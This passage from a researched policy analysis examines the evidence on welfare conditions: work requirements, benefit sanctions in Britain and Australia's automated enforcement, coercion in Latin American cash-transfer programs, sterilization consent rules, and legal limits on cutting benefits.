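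The law requires states to check payroll and other data before asking people for proof, and to give 30 days' notice before ending coverage. These rules improve on Arkansas's system, though Arkansas also checked its own data and spared two-thirds of enrollees from reporting. Good communication may not be enough either. *Health Navigator Perspectives on Implementation of Healthy Michigan Plan Work Requirements* reports that trained advisers praised Michigan's materials for a similar requirement but still found the rule hard to navigate. Enrollees had trouble with internet access, telephones and transport. Michigan's requirement ended before anyone lost coverage.

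States may start before the deadline, and Nebraska announced in December 2025 that it would do so on 1 May 2026. *The role of nonfinancial factors in the Congressional Budget Office's health insurance coverage projections* (2026) notes that only Arkansas and Georgia had put a requirement fully into effect before this law. Forecasts for some forty states therefore rest on very little experience. Besser (2026) objects to the federal rules in *Comments from Richard Besser, MD, on Medicaid Work Requirements Interim Final Rule* and points to the longer record of cash welfare. He reports that 36% of people who left cash welfare did so because of a sanction or because they had not completed the verification procedures.

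### Food assistance: fewer recipients, no more workers

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps) limits adults without dependents to three months of benefits in three years unless they work or train for about 20 hours a week. Virginia suspended this rule between 2009 and 2013, when jobs were scarce, and then brought it back.

Gray, Leive and colleagues (2023), in *Employed in a SNAP?*, linked Virginia's food assistance records to earnings records. The work requirement then stopped applying at age 50, so they compared people just below and just above that age, who were otherwise much alike. The requirement raised the share of existing participants who left the program by 23 percentage points (64%), from about 36% to 59%. It cut participation among those it covered by 53%, and homeless people were especially likely to drop out. Employment did not rise. Some versions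 of the analysis suggest higher earnings, but that result depends on how the researchers set up the comparison.

People close to 50 may respond differently from people of 25, so the study is strongest for the older end of the group. Its findings are consistent with the wider literature, though. A Brookings review (2025) concluded that the best evidence shows no increase in employment and a large fall in participation. *SNAP and Employment*, from the conservative think tank AEI, treats the effect on employment as less settled but agrees that studies find the fall in participation more consistently.

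Irregular hours may explain part of the loss. The Hamilton Project's *Who loses SNAP benefits if additional work requirements are imposed?* examined the adults a proposed stricter rule would have covered. More than 60% were in the labor force at some point in the year, but two-thirds of those worked less than 20 hours a week at some point. A waiter can fail a monthly test because the employer cut shifts that month.

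Gray and colleagues calculate that scrapping the rule would probably deliver more to poor adults per public dollar than other programs aimed at them, because the rule removed many people without raising employment. Congress instead widened the rule in 2025. *Work Requirements Under Review* (Gadwah-Meaden, 2025) notes that the new law extended it to people as old as 64 and ended an exemption for homeless people.

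### Britain: sanctions and later earnings

In Britain, people on universal credit with little or no income must look for work and attend jobcentre appointments. If they miss an appointment without a good reason, the Department for Work and Pensions cuts their payment. More than nine in ten sanctions are for lower-level failures of this kind.

The department was slow to find out what effects sanctions had. The National Audit Office's *Audit insights Benefit Sanctions* (2017) pointed out that the department had not used its own data to do so. Civil Service World's *Long-suppressed DWP report shows benefits sanctions 'slow progress into work'* reports that officials finished a study in August 2020 but withheld it until the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, forced its release. Asked in Parliament in October 2025 for a recent assessment, the minister referred to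 the same study in her answer the next month (Sherlock, 2025, *Social Security Benefits*).

The Department for Work and Pensions' *The Impact of Benefit Sanctions on Employment Outcomes* (2023) followed about 600,000 claimants between January 2016 and August 2018 and compared the rate at which people left benefits after a sanction with the rate among similar claimants who had not been sanctioned. It also compared the earnings of 1.27 million claimants in the six months before and after their first period in the group with the heaviest job-search duties.

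| Outcome | Estimated effect of a sanction |
|---|---|
| Leaving universal credit for any reason | 8% faster |
| Leaving with payroll earnings | 24% slower |
| Leaving without payroll earnings | 86% faster |
| Moving from the full job-search group into some paid work, on or off benefits | 3% slower |
| Earnings in the following six months | £34 a month lower |

Sanctions mainly moved people off benefits without moving them into jobs. Some may have become self-employed, which payroll data do not include, and others may have relied on a partner or had nobody to rely on. Sanctioned claimants who found work were employed for almost as many months as other claimants but earned £32 a month less while employed. Their total loss was about 8% of what they would otherwise have earned. The department attributes this to people accepting worse-paid jobs when they are under greater financial pressure.

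Some of the effect may come from differences between the claimants rather than from the sanctions. Sanctioned claimants had earned £162 a month before their claim, compared with £349 for the rest, and the department concedes that its method may not remove every difference between the two groups. A person in crisis may miss an appointment and also fail to find a good job, with or without a sanction. The estimated loss was £15 a month for people with one sanction in a series, £79 for those who reached a second and £94 for those who reached a third. The loss may grow because sanctions do cumulative damage, or because the people in most trouble receive the most sanctions.

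### Results that favor conditions

Studies of sanctions in other countries are more encouraging. The department's report summarizes a National Audit Office review of 13 publications on unemployment insurance in six European countries, including Britain. Twelve found that a sanction made people more likely to leave benefits for work. All four that examined earnings found lower pay, and the National Audit Office adds that the faster moves into work could be short-lived. British results may look worse because the samples differ. Unemployment insurance covers people with a recent record of steady work, while universal credit also covers people who have rarely had steady work.

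In Britain, claimants with a health condition moved from the full job-search group into paid work 23% faster after a sanction, and their later earnings did not fall. But this group also had the sharpest rise in people leaving universal credit without payroll earnings, to more than twice the usual rate. Sanctions seem to have pushed some of these claimants into work and others off the benefit.

The British study also leaves out deterrence, which is the main purpose of a sanction. Every claimant faces the threat, so the department had no unthreatened group for comparison. After August 2018, fewer than 3% of claimants were under a sanction. In a group of 1,000, the lower earnings of those 30 people would add up to about £1,000 a month. If the threat raised the earnings of the other 970 by an average of little more than £1 a month, that would make up the loss. This is a serious argument for conditions,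 and the department cites British trials in which conditions backed by sanctions sped up moves into work. But higher earnings for others do not help the sanctioned claimants, who also lose part of their benefit and were poorer to begin with.

Sommers and colleagues summarize the results of American welfare-to-work programs in the 1990s as modest, short-term increases in employment with no increase in income. Participants worked more, but their earnings mostly replaced the benefits they lost. Over longer periods, benefits themselves may help people work. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *New evidence suggests that receiving benefits from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* describes a study that found food assistance reduced work at first but increased it over three years.

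### Australia: enforcement by software

Australia has automated much of its enforcement. Since 2018 its Targeted Compliance Framework has managed jobseekers' "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The main steps, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) and a review by the consultancy Deloitte describe them, are these:

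1. A private employment provider, under contract to the government, usually sets the tasks and records a failure when the jobseeker misses one.
2. The jobseeker has five business days to give a valid reason or get back in touch. Otherwise the system suspends the payment. A failure without a valid reason also earns a demerit point.
3. After five demerits in six months, officials at Services Australia, the government's payments agency, check whether the tasks were within the person's ability.
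4. If the officials decide that they were, the person enters the Penalty Zone, where any new failure suspends the payment at once.
5. The first unexcused failure there costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third ends the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

An error in what the provider enters can carry through to every later decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that officials rejected 27% of the 18,170 failures they investigated in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024. In those cases, about 4,900 in all, the system had suspended someone's payment before an official heard a good reason. The most common reasons were illness and confusion over the date, time or place. In 7% of the rejected cases no failure had occurred, for instance because the person had attended on time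 or had never received proper notice.

The check in the third step also came late. In one quarter of 2024, officials decided that 51% of the people they assessed could not have done the tasks their providers had set. Most of these decisions relied on information the jobseeker had only just disclosed. This put people at a disadvantage if they were ashamed of an illness, spoke little English or assumed that the provider had passed on what they said.

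The system routinely suspends payments. In the last quarter of 2024, it did so for about 195,000 people, three in ten of those with obligations, according to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025). Many suspensions end once the person gets in touch. But the standard payment for a single person is already below the Ombudsman's poverty line figure of A$978 a fortnight, so even a short delay can mean unpaid rent.

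Software flaws dating from 2018 also caused 1,165 people to wrongly receive demerits, suspensions and cancellations before the department acted. While fixing them, its staff introduced another flaw that affected 73 people. A third pushed 88 people toward penalties even after their fifth demerit had been removed. Deloitte found that in two of the three incidents the code worked as designed, but its designers had translated the rules wrongly. Catching such mistakes requires comparing what a program does with the law, because testing whether it runs as designed would miss them.

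Until April 2022, an official who found a third unexcused failure had to cancel the person's payment. From then on, the amended act said that the official "may" cancel it, which required a judgment about whether this was the right response. But the software stayed the same, so when officials recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse, the computer still cancelled the payment immediately. This happened to 964 people before the department paused these cancellations in July 2024. First Nations people made up 46% of them but only about 16% of those using the employment service. By December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people an average of about A$1,450 each. A further 45 people lost payments under a related power after officials had decided to stop using it.

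Deloitte's evidence needs some care because the firm corrected faulty citations in its published statement in September 2025, and Deloitte (2025) apologized to the department the next month for the quality of its longer report. But the counts of people affected come from the department, and the Ombudsman independently reached similar conclusions.

Problems continued after the pauses. O'Donovan (2026), in *An Australian’s Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish*, describes a man who claimed unemployment benefit in June 2025 and waited five weeks for approval. Two days later the agency cancelled the payment because he had not agreed to a job plan within 28 days of his interview. A tribunal decided his case almost a year after the cancellation.

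The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations resumed two of the paused penalties on 26 October 2026 and expects to resume the rest in early 2027. One of the two cancels payments to people who do not get back in touch within four weeks of a suspension. Officials cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the resumed rules in a single year before the pause, according to *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026). *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (The Point, 2026) reports that welfare groups had urged the government not to resume the penalties. The safeguards for automated decisions that Parliament required in 2022 were still in draft.

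In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's secretary, Duggan, promises human involvement in key decisions before the remaining penalties resume. That promise is weaker than it sounds, because the old system also involved a human. An official interviewed the jobseeker, judged the excuse and entered the answer to one question, and the software then determined the answer to the next question automatically.

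### How far this carries over to an economy without jobs

The benefits of work requirements depend much more on the job market than the losses do. The British department's report explains why. In theory, a sanction makes unemployment less attractive, so people search harder and accept lower pay. But it also makes giving up the search more attractive, especially to people with poor job prospects. The European studies mostly cover people with good prospects, while the British one mostly covers people with worse prospects. If machines did most paid work, most people's prospects would be worse still.

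Suppose a requirement prompts 100 more people in every 1,000 to look for work. If each has a 10% chance of finding a job in a given month, ten more people find one that month, but if the chance is 1%, only one does. If the payment system wrongly stops 1% of payments each month, ten people lose income in either case.

When vacancies are few, a search requirement may also just change who fills them. The Ombudsman went further, arguing that most Australian jobseekers were unlikely to find lasting work however hard they tried, because unemployment was already close to the lowest rate the economy could sustain. That is overstated for 2025, since people constantly move in and out of unemployment even when the total barely changes. It would be more accurate in an economy where the number of jobs was shrinking. American food assistance already allows for a shortage of jobs, and Virginia's suspension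 of its work rule during the last deep slump is a precedent for suspending the search requirement that Anthropic's plan would leave in place.

Reporting would probably become harder in an automated economy. Arkansas could exempt most people from reporting because agencies already held data on wages and disability. Without wages there would be no payroll data, and nobody routinely records how many hours a person spends volunteering, studying or caring for a parent. Recipients would have to prove those hours themselves, or the agency would have to watch them more closely.

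Other differences could reduce the number of people who drop out by accident. Many people who lost coverage in Arkansas were healthy and may not have noticed right away, while people living entirely on a public payment would make sure they knew its rules. Former office workers may cope better with forms than the people these programs now cover, and AI assistants could file the reports.

But the British claimants who left benefits without a job could do so only because they had something else to live on or were willing to go without. People with no other income could not leave. Most would do whatever the agency asked, so few would lose support even if the condition was a heavy burden, and an agency that measured success by compliance would see no problem. The few people it cut off by mistake would lose their entire income.

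## Interviews and surveys: how recipients experience conditions

Peru's conditional cash transfer program, Juntos, is a success if judged by compliance. In the introduction to her book *Unjust Conditions* (2018), the researcher Tara Cookson reports that 96% of families meet the program's conditions. She spent ten months in Peru, until July 2013, studying what lay behind that figure in two rural districts of Cajamarca, in the northern Andes. She interviewed officials from the minister down, followed the field staff who enforce the conditions, and waited until she had known the mothers for about seven months before holding her main interviews with them.

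### Unofficial duties in Peru

Juntos pays a mother 200 soles, about $70, every two months. Officially, she must attend prenatal checks, take young children to regular checkups and keep older ones in school. Mothers told Cookson that they also had to grow vegetable gardens, build latrines, cook for the school lunch program, march in political parades, paint the Juntos flag on their houses and give birth in a clinic. Cookson calls these demands shadow conditions. Every mother she interviewed named at least two, most named four or five, and none knew exactly what the official rules were.

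These demands carried a threat of suspension from the program. At one meeting, a local manager (Juntos's term for its field staff) and a day-care worker told about eighty mothers that they risked losing the payment unless they left children under three at the state day care. No such rule existed. In later focus groups, half the mothers said they had cried when they left their children there, while the other half were glad of the free time and the food. Mothers also had to keep gardens in villages that were short of drinking water. Like the American patients in *Relf*, the mothers complied because they believed the threat.

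Cookson saw how one of these duties arose:

1. Headquarters in Lima, wanting proof that local managers were at work, required them to collect a signature from a local authority.
2. A manager went to a school director for hers. He complained that mothers were refusing to cook unpaid for the lunch program or to pay for a cook.
3. The mothers had told him, correctly, that they only had to meet the health and education conditions. The manager herself had said so.
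4. She needed his signature and access to his attendance records, so she denied having said it and agreed that he could announce that the mothers must help.

A rule meant to supervise staff thus created a new demand on recipients. In *The unseen gender impact of conditionality*, Cookson adds that many managers believed the extra duties were good for families. Officials in Lima knew about the practice and saw it mainly as a distraction from the program's goals.

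The most dangerous demand was that women give birth in a clinic. Local managers said this was compulsory, but a nurse at the same meeting said it was not. Some women walked for hours in labor to clinics that might be closed, and one district's only ambulance had not worked for a year. Health staff also made some women who gave birth at home pay a fine before issuing the baby's birth certificate. Clinic births can save lives where the clinic is open and within reach, so the aim was reasonable, but the threat of penalties applied to women who could not safely comply.

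Complying also took time. Women walked to meetings, clinics and the district capital, and then waited. One group left home at five in the afternoon the day before payday, walked for four hours and slept outside the town hall. If they collected their money at noon and walked straight back, they were away for 23 hours. Cookson counts this time as a burden of the conditions, but women would also have had to collect an unconditional payment. The conditions added the meetings, the repeated trips to closed clinics and the unpaid work of volunteers called Mother Leaders, who helped to monitor their neighbors. According to an overview by the research service GSDRC, no conditional cash program measures the burden of compliance on recipients.

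Some of the rules made it public which families received aid. Every passerby could tell from the flag. On payday, officials posted recipients' names and identity numbers on the town hall, and a guard filmed the mothers as they went in. Local managers lectured the mothers on hygiene and motherhood, and one woman assured her manager that she no longer neglected her children.

Mothers could complain online, by telephone or at the regional office. But many could not read or had no internet connection, the office was hours away, and Cookson saw its guard turn rural women back. In an extract from the book, she describes how local managers and two bank cashiers took about a million soles from recipients' accounts over two years by telling mothers they would not be paid that time. The theft was discovered about a year after her fieldwork.

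### Pressure over contraception in Mexico

Mexico's Progresa, later renamed Oportunidades, set no conditions on childbearing, but it required women to attend clinics and follow medical advice about their health. *Unintended consequences* (Smith-Oka 2009) describes how doctors and nurses in northern Veracruz took complying with the program to mean following all their instructions, including those on family planning.

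Smith-Oka lived for 13 months between 2004 and 2007 in a village of 600 Nahua people, members of Mexico's largest indigenous group. She interviewed 53 women there and observed or interviewed staff and patients at two clinics and a hospital. The program paid about $70 a month, often more than half of a family's income. Over 30% of the women said they and women they knew had felt forced in their dealings with medical staff, and all of them thought staff compelled patients to follow orders. One said staff had tried three times to persuade her to be sterilized. She refused, but she believed they had made other women have the procedure. A doctor told Smith-Oka that the program forced women to come in.

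These accounts are stronger evidence of pressure than of forced operations, since several of the most serious statements are about women other than the speaker. Many of the women resisted, and Smith-Oka does not report that anyone lost the payment for refusing contraception. A woman might understandably fear losing it, though, because the staff who urged her to have the operation also certified her attendance.

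The Guttmacher Institute summarizes a larger, more favorable comparison, in which contraceptive use rose more during the first two years among women in communities with the program than among women in communities still waiting for it. Some of these women may have gained access to contraception they wanted, and others may have given in to pressure from a nurse. The figures don't distinguish between the two. Pressure could also come from home. A nurse told Smith-Oka that when some patients said their husbands would not allow contraception, staff replied that they did not need permission. The same nurse called women who declined contraception ignorant.

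Mexican research cited by Cookson found that mothers in Oportunidades also had to do unofficial work, collecting rubbish and cleaning schools. Officials called the work voluntary, but the mothers considered it undignified and said it kept them from other tasks, including paid work. Mexico's government eventually removed the program's health component, citing abuses, although some policy experts thought those claims were unfounded.

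### Repeated interviews in Britain

The Welfare Conditionality project, run by six British universities from 2013 to 2018, followed people over time. Its first round of interviews included 481 people in England and Scotland, including jobseekers, disabled people, lone parents, migrants and homeless people (Dwyer 2018, *Final Findings Report*). The team also interviewed 52 policy specialists and held 27 focus groups with service staff.

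Most interviewees' employment changed little between interviews. A minority moved in and out of insecure jobs, and lasting moves off benefits into work were extremely rare. For what Dwyer calls a substantial minority, conditions led to deeper poverty, worse health, withdrawal from the benefit system or crime to get by. Staff were supposed to relax the requirements for people who were homeless, ill or raising children alone, but did not routinely do so. When people did find work or change harmful behavior, the main reason, judging by the interviews, was useful personal support rather than sanctions.

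The project cannot show how common these experiences are among all claimants. Support organizations helped find the interviewees, so people in difficulty were probably overrepresented. The University of York's *Welfare conditionality is ineffective* reports that the findings rest on repeat interviews with 339 people, which leaves out about three in ten of the original participants. Some of those who dropped out may have found jobs, and others may have been in too much trouble to reach. The broad result still agrees with the Department for Work and Pensions' own records, which show sanctions moving people off benefits more often than into work.

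Most interviewees nevertheless supported the principle of conditions. They thought rights should come with responsibilities, and they counted unpaid care as a contribution. But they objected to how officials applied the rules and widely considered the harsher sanctions unjust. The researchers' 2018 report called for milder sanctions and a review of the system, and a later book, Dwyer, Scullion and Jones's *The Impacts of Welfare Conditionality*, calls for abandoning sanctions.

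### Recipients who approve of conditions

The strongest approval of conditions comes from Zambia. For *Preferences for conditioning and being conditioned*, Schüring (2011) interviewed 216 recipients of a cash program for extremely poor households in Monze district. The program was supposed to impose conditions in some communities and not in others, but officials did not carry out this plan properly, so recipients had different beliefs about the rules. Of those who thought they were under a condition, 97% said it had empowered them, and none said the opposite. Of those who thought they were under no condition, 92% expected that one would be empowering.

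Some recipients told Schüring that they valued conditions as guidance on how to use the money. Others worried that, without official rules, they might break an informal one and lose their place in the program, so a published condition gave them security. Still others used the condition in arguments at home. A woman who wants her daughter to stay in school, for example, can tell her husband that the money depends on it.

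Conditions can plausibly give women more say at home. The Guttmacher Institute reports that women's autonomy within the household improved more in the first year in places where Mexico had introduced Oportunidades. But the program also paid women directly, and the cash alone may have strengthened their position. Orton (2014), in *Conditional Cash Transfers and the Human Right to Social Security*, accepts that a condition can give some family members more bargaining power, but warns that it also entrenches caring as a mother's duty. A condition can therefore give a woman an argument to use with her husband while adding to her unpaid work.

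Some mothers in Peru welcomed the rules too. One chronically ill mother told Cookson she liked learning from the local managers how to keep her home cleaner. Streuli, who worked with 49 children aged 6 to 14 and with parents and staff, found that Juntos was getting children to school regularly, which many mothers wanted anyway.

### What officials and the public prefer

Schüring also surveyed people who might set or vote for conditions, and ran an experiment in 25 villages. Each participant distributed 20 tokens, representing money, among ten villagers and could attach conditions such as schooling, vaccination or community work. In half of the design, participants allocated tokens within their own group, including to themselves.

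| Who chose | Number | Share choosing conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and members of parliament | 44 | 68% |
| University students | 396 | 86% |
| Adults in public places in Lusaka | 435 | 71% |
| Villagers, choosing individually | 500 | 69% of transfers |
| Villagers, choosing in groups of ten | 50 groups | 58% of transfers |
| Villagers, for tokens they gave themselves | About half of the 500 | 70.5% |

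Only half of the staff interviewed in the ministry responsible for social assistance favored conditions, and some feared that conditions would overburden the government and exclude people who qualified for help. In Lusaka, people who described themselves as very poor were less likely to choose conditions, while villagers who mistrusted their community were more likely to choose them. Villagers most often said they had attached a condition to guide the recipient, and about a third said they had done so to prevent abuse.

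Schüring's survey found a preference for conditional programs, but Schüring did not ask whether people would oppose an unconditional program if it were the only one on offer. The survey experiments in Brazil and Turkey, which directly compared support for the two kinds, found only a marginal difference.

People's choices about their own tokens are the best evidence that their approval was more than politeness. Most attached a condition to their own money even though it reduced their payout. But the stakes were tiny. Each token stood for about $10 but paid out only ten cents, and a schooling condition cost about four cents per child. People attached conditions to their own tokens less often when they had given themselves five or more (50%, against 78% for smaller amounts) and when their village already had the cash program (62%, against 85% elsewhere). Experience with the program may therefore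 weaken the wish for conditions, although villagers deciding for another group showed no such pattern.

### What trials miss

A randomized trial compares the rules that researchers or officials assign, while interviews can show which rules people think they have to follow. If someone had tested Juntos against unconditional cash, the conditional group would have been doing unpaid cooking, marching in parades and giving birth in distant clinics. Researchers would have attributed all the resulting effects to a condition on schooling and checkups.

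Interviews cannot show what the same people would have done without the condition, and 53 women in one village cannot represent millions of recipients. Cookson's account of how managers and teachers trade favors is convincing because she watched it happen, but nobody knows how many districts it happens in. Asking a random sample of recipients what they believe they must do to be paid would be a cheap way to measure this.

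### When approval counts as consent

People who depend on a payment have a reason to speak well of its rules. Cookson's first interviewee, Luz, gave answers that seemed censored, although a trusted acquaintance with no connection to Juntos had introduced them. Luz apparently took the interview as a check on whether she was a responsible mother. In Zambia, researchers announced their interviews at community meetings, and a local welfare committee told recipients who had not attended. Some of those recipients may have thought their answers could affect their payments.

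Dependence cannot explain all the approval of conditions. About 90% of the villagers in the Zambian experiment also said that conditions would be empowering, and 10 of the 25 villages had no cash program, though people there may have hoped to get one. British interviewees endorsed the principle of conditions but freely criticized how they worked in practice, which frightened people usually don't do. Some recipients clearly think that people who receive help should do something in return.

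Fear of losing the payment should lead recipients to hide complaints more often than to invent them, so a recipient's complaint is better evidence than the same person's praise. However, a sympathetic researcher may encourage complaints, just as an official may encourage praise.

Most Zambian villagers who chose a condition chose schooling, which many parents already want for their children. A mother's approval of a rule whose aim she shares doesn't show that she would approve of having to take part in a parade, use a day-care center she distrusts or have an operation. Schüring thinks opinions might have been different if officials had enforced the conditions strictly or if the conditions had gone against recipients' interests.

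Refusal would be clearer evidence of what recipients think of a condition, but few can afford to risk losing the payment. In one of Cookson's focus groups, only one mother, Eufemia, had refused to use the day care, because her husband thought the program was more trouble than it was worth. The others could have refused too, since no rule actually required them to use it. Finding out whether they agreed with the supposed rule would have meant first telling them that their payment was safe.

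## Safeguards and how well they have held

American doctors must tell a patient, before a sterilization that a federal program pays for, that she will lose no benefits if she refuses. They must then normally wait at least a month before operating.

### Consent rules in the United States

Federal officials wrote these rules after *Relf v. Weinberger*. The current versions, *Informed consent* in the Code of Federal Regulations and *Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older*, require the following steps:

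1. A staff member explains the operation, its risks and the alternatives, and says that it is irreversible. The patient also hears that she can refuse or change her mind without losing care or federal benefits. She may have a witness of her choice present.
2. The patient, who must be at least 21, signs a consent form. Staff cannot take her consent during labor, while she is seeking an abortion, or when alcohol or drugs affect her awareness.
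3. Between 30 and 180 days pass. The minimum falls to 72 hours if she gives birth prematurely or needs emergency abdominal surgery.
4. Shortly before operating, the doctor repeats that refusing will cost her no federal benefits. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the doctor to certify this on the form.

Under these rules the Relf sisters would have been too young, and Mrs. Waters's doctor could not have obtained her consent during childbirth. The rules are enforced mainly through Medicaid, which does not pay for the operation without a valid form.

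California had similar rules, but its prisons often broke them. The California State Auditor's *Sterilization of Female Inmates* (2014) examined 144 tubal ligations on prisoners over eight years and found faulty consent in 39 cases. In 27 of these, no doctor had signed the form to certify that the woman understood the operation, and in 18 the waiting period may have been too short. All but one of the 144 operations lacked the approvals that state rules required. A lawyer for the prison medical service argued that the consent rules applied only to hospitals, although prison staff had obtained at least 19 of the faulty consents. The service said it learned of the operations in January 2010, after a legal advocacy group complained. The number of operations then fell sharply, and the last took place in 2011.

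Where Medicaid does enforce the rule, it also stops some women who want the operation. Godcharles, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests*, followed 223 women who asked a Philadelphia hospital for sterilization around the time they gave birth. Ninety-one went home without it, and only 19 of them had it within a year. The hospital's data do not show why each request failed, but several earlier studies found that a missing or invalid Medicaid form was the most common reason. *Neighbourhood socioeconomic position, prenatal care and fulfilment of postpartum permanent contraception* points out that a woman has to sign the form during prenatal care to have the operation before she leaves the hospital. The rule is therefore hardest on women who get little prenatal care.

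Privately insured women face no such federal wait, so the rule fails Standing's test that a policy should not impose controls on the poor that freer people do not face. The 30-day wait can prevent a willing patient from having the operation, while the assurance about benefits does her no harm. Congress could shorten the wait and keep the assurance and the ban on taking consent during labor.

### Bans on quotas and on withholding other benefits

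In 1994, governments at a United Nations conference in Cairo agreed on a program for population policy. They declared that "any form of coercion has no part to play" in family planning, according to the passage reproduced by IISD, a research institute. They also agreed that governments should not set providers quotas for recruiting clients. The program is not a treaty, and no court or agency enforces it.

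India signed, and it dropped its central targets, but several of its states adopted their own rewards and penalties. Sen and Iyer list three states that gave awards for performance in family planning and three that barred people with too many children from elected office. They fear that an ambitious man might cast off his wife to qualify for office, while a woman would have to abandon her children. They also warn against rewarding or penalizing whole villages, because the dominant families would put pressure on the rest. A rule that protects people only from officials would not stop this pressure from neighbors.

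The Tiahrt amendment, which the US Congress first passed in 1998, has more force because it governs money. It applies to voluntary family planning projects that receive American aid. According to USAID's *Requirements for Voluntary Family Planning Projects, The Tiahrt Amendment* (2022), it sets these limits, among others:

- Staff may not work under quotas for births or for people accepting contraception, although planners may use estimates in their budgets.
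- Projects may not pay clients for accepting a method, or pay staff for reaching a target.
- Projects may not deny any right or benefit, including welfare and health care, to a person who declines.

These are the main mechanisms that courts and inquiries had already found in India and later found in Peru. If the head of USAID, the American aid agency, determines that a project has broken one of these rules, the agency must report it to Congress within 60 days.

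By 2008 the agency had reported three breaches, according to the USAID Office of Inspector General's *Audit of USAID's Effectiveness in Complying with Tiahrt Voluntary Family Planning Requirements* (2008). In Guatemala a partner organization had set targets and rewarded staff for meeting them. In the Philippines two of about 1,500 local governments had set targets. The agency's Guatemala office took nine months to tell Washington about its suspicions, and Washington took two more to tell Congress. The agency still met the 60-day legal deadline, which starts only when its head determines that a breach occurred.

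Three breaches in a program that worked in more than fifty countries could mean that the ban succeeded or that few people checked for them. The inspectors found no further breaches at headquarters or in Bolivia, Ethiopia or Mali. But two of the five routine audits they reviewed had not tested for breaches, and some staff in Mali did not know even the basic rules. *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care* adds that the threat of losing aid may discourage honest reporting.

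The amendment never applied to governments' own money, so India and Bangladesh could go on paying clients. According to KFF's *U.S. International Family Planning & Reproductive Health*, Congress has kept the amendment in force, but the Trump administration has frozen or eliminated most of the funding it covers since early 2025. USAID's own guidelines on voluntary sterilization lapsed when the government dissolved the agency.

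A national government can challenge a province that links aid to sterilization, as happened in Indonesia. In spring 2025 Dedi Mulyadi, the governor of West Java, proposed requiring vasectomy for social assistance. He also offered poor men 500,000 rupiah (about $30) for the operation (Suherlan, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025, *W. Java Governor's vasectomy-for-aid plan sparks backlash*). A national minister responded that provinces "cannot make their own rules" (ANTARA, *West Java's vasectomy-for-aid plan lacks legitimacy*), and the head of the human rights commission also objected (ANTARA, *Rights commission opposes governor's vasectomy-for-aid plan*).

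The cash program went ahead, and by June more than 200 men in one district had volunteered and doctors had operated on 60, according to The Nation Thailand's *Indonesian province dangles cash for men to get vasectomy*. The payment is nearly a month's income at the province's poverty line, and part of the program's budget comes from the social assistance fund. This improves on the original plan because men who decline the cash lose nothing they already had, but the poorest are still the most likely to accept.

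Regulators could detect pressure sooner if they asked patients about specific facts instead of waiting for complaints. *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care* uses three existing survey questions, which ask whether anyone told the woman about other methods, about side effects, and about what to do if she had them. Across 29 countries, only 28% of sterilized women answered yes to all three. Regulators could also ask whether she made money. India calls its payments compensation for expenses, but 47% of the women who received one got more than they had spent. India's Supreme Court ordered an end to sterilization camps, where that share was 27.5%. Most payments go to women in ordinary public hospitals and health centers, which the order left open.

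### A minimum that officials may not cut

Germany's constitution guarantees everyone the means for a dignified life. In November 2019 the Federal Constitutional Court applied this guarantee to sanctions on unemployed people. At the time, job centres could cut the standard benefit by 30% for a first breach of a work-related duty and by 60% for a second within a year. Further breaches could end all payments, including those for rent. The court forbade cuts above 30% and allowed the 30% cut only if officials could make exceptions for hardship and restore the full benefit once the person cooperated.

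The standard benefit was meant to cover only the minimum, so even a 30% cut took people below it. The court accepted this because people could end the cut by cooperating. It was much stricter about evidence. After nearly fifteen years of sanctions, the government still could not show that the harsher ones moved people into work. On the logarithmic model, a person with no other income would accept a burden of up to 0.36 to avoid losing 30% of a payment, and a burden of any size to avoid losing all of it.

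The court made one exception, allowing the state to withdraw support completely from a person who, without good reason, refused a real and acceptable job that paid enough to live on. In 2024, parliament used this exception to let job centres withhold the standard benefit, but not rent payments, for up to two months from people who deliberately refuse such work. In December 2025, the cabinet approved a stricter bill, to take effect from July 2026. It would end the standard benefit after a third missed appointment in a row, and rent payments too if the person still did not get in touch.

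Some people who never appear may not need the money, as supporters can argue, but Australian officials found that illness and confusion over dates were the most common good reasons for missing a task. The court's exception also applies only if there was a job the person could have taken. If machines did most paid work, few people could lose their benefit under that exception, but anyone could still be penalized for missing an appointment.

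### Warnings before cuts

Brazil's Bolsa Família protects families by escalating penalties gradually. Under rules the ministry set in 2012, a first failure to meet the school or health conditions brings only a warning. After a second, the program blocks the payment for a month, but the family can collect the money later. Repeated failures lead to two-month suspensions, and the family loses that money. The program can cancel the benefit only after social workers have followed the family's case for a year.

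Some failures to meet the conditions do not count against a family. Krubiner (2015), in *Which Strings Attached?*, reports that a family cut off by flooded roads keeps its money if it meets the conditions again once the roads reopen. The program's manual for indigenous communities also recognizes that some places have no adequate school or clinic.

A social worker who visits can find an obstacle that would otherwise make a recipient fail the same requirement every month. Arkansas permitted three failures, but that did not solve this problem.

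No trial has compared Brazil's sequence with a stricter or looser one, so its effect on schooling is unknown. Across countries, programs that strictly enforced attendance raised enrollment somewhat more than programs with loose conditions or none. Visits also carry a risk, since in Peru the field staff who visited mothers also invented extra duties for them. Visits would be safer if the visitor had no power to stop the payment.

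### Payment for an iris scan

Two countries have limited what a private company may buy. World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to give them digital proof that each is a unique human. Its founders have suggested that this proof could help distribute a basic income. The project attracted users by giving them its own cryptocurrency.

In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority ordered the company behind World to stop offering cryptocurrency or any other payment for scans. Brazilian law requires that people consent freely to the use of sensitive data. The authority reasoned that money could interfere with that freedom, especially for people in need. It rejected the company's appeal and in March threatened a fine of 50,000 reais a day if the payments resumed.

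Kenya's High Court ruled in May 2025 on scans from 2023, when people queued in Nairobi for tokens worth about $50. It held that the company had improperly induced consent with cryptocurrency and had not adequately assessed the risks to privacy. The court ordered the company to delete the data within seven days under the data commissioner's supervision.

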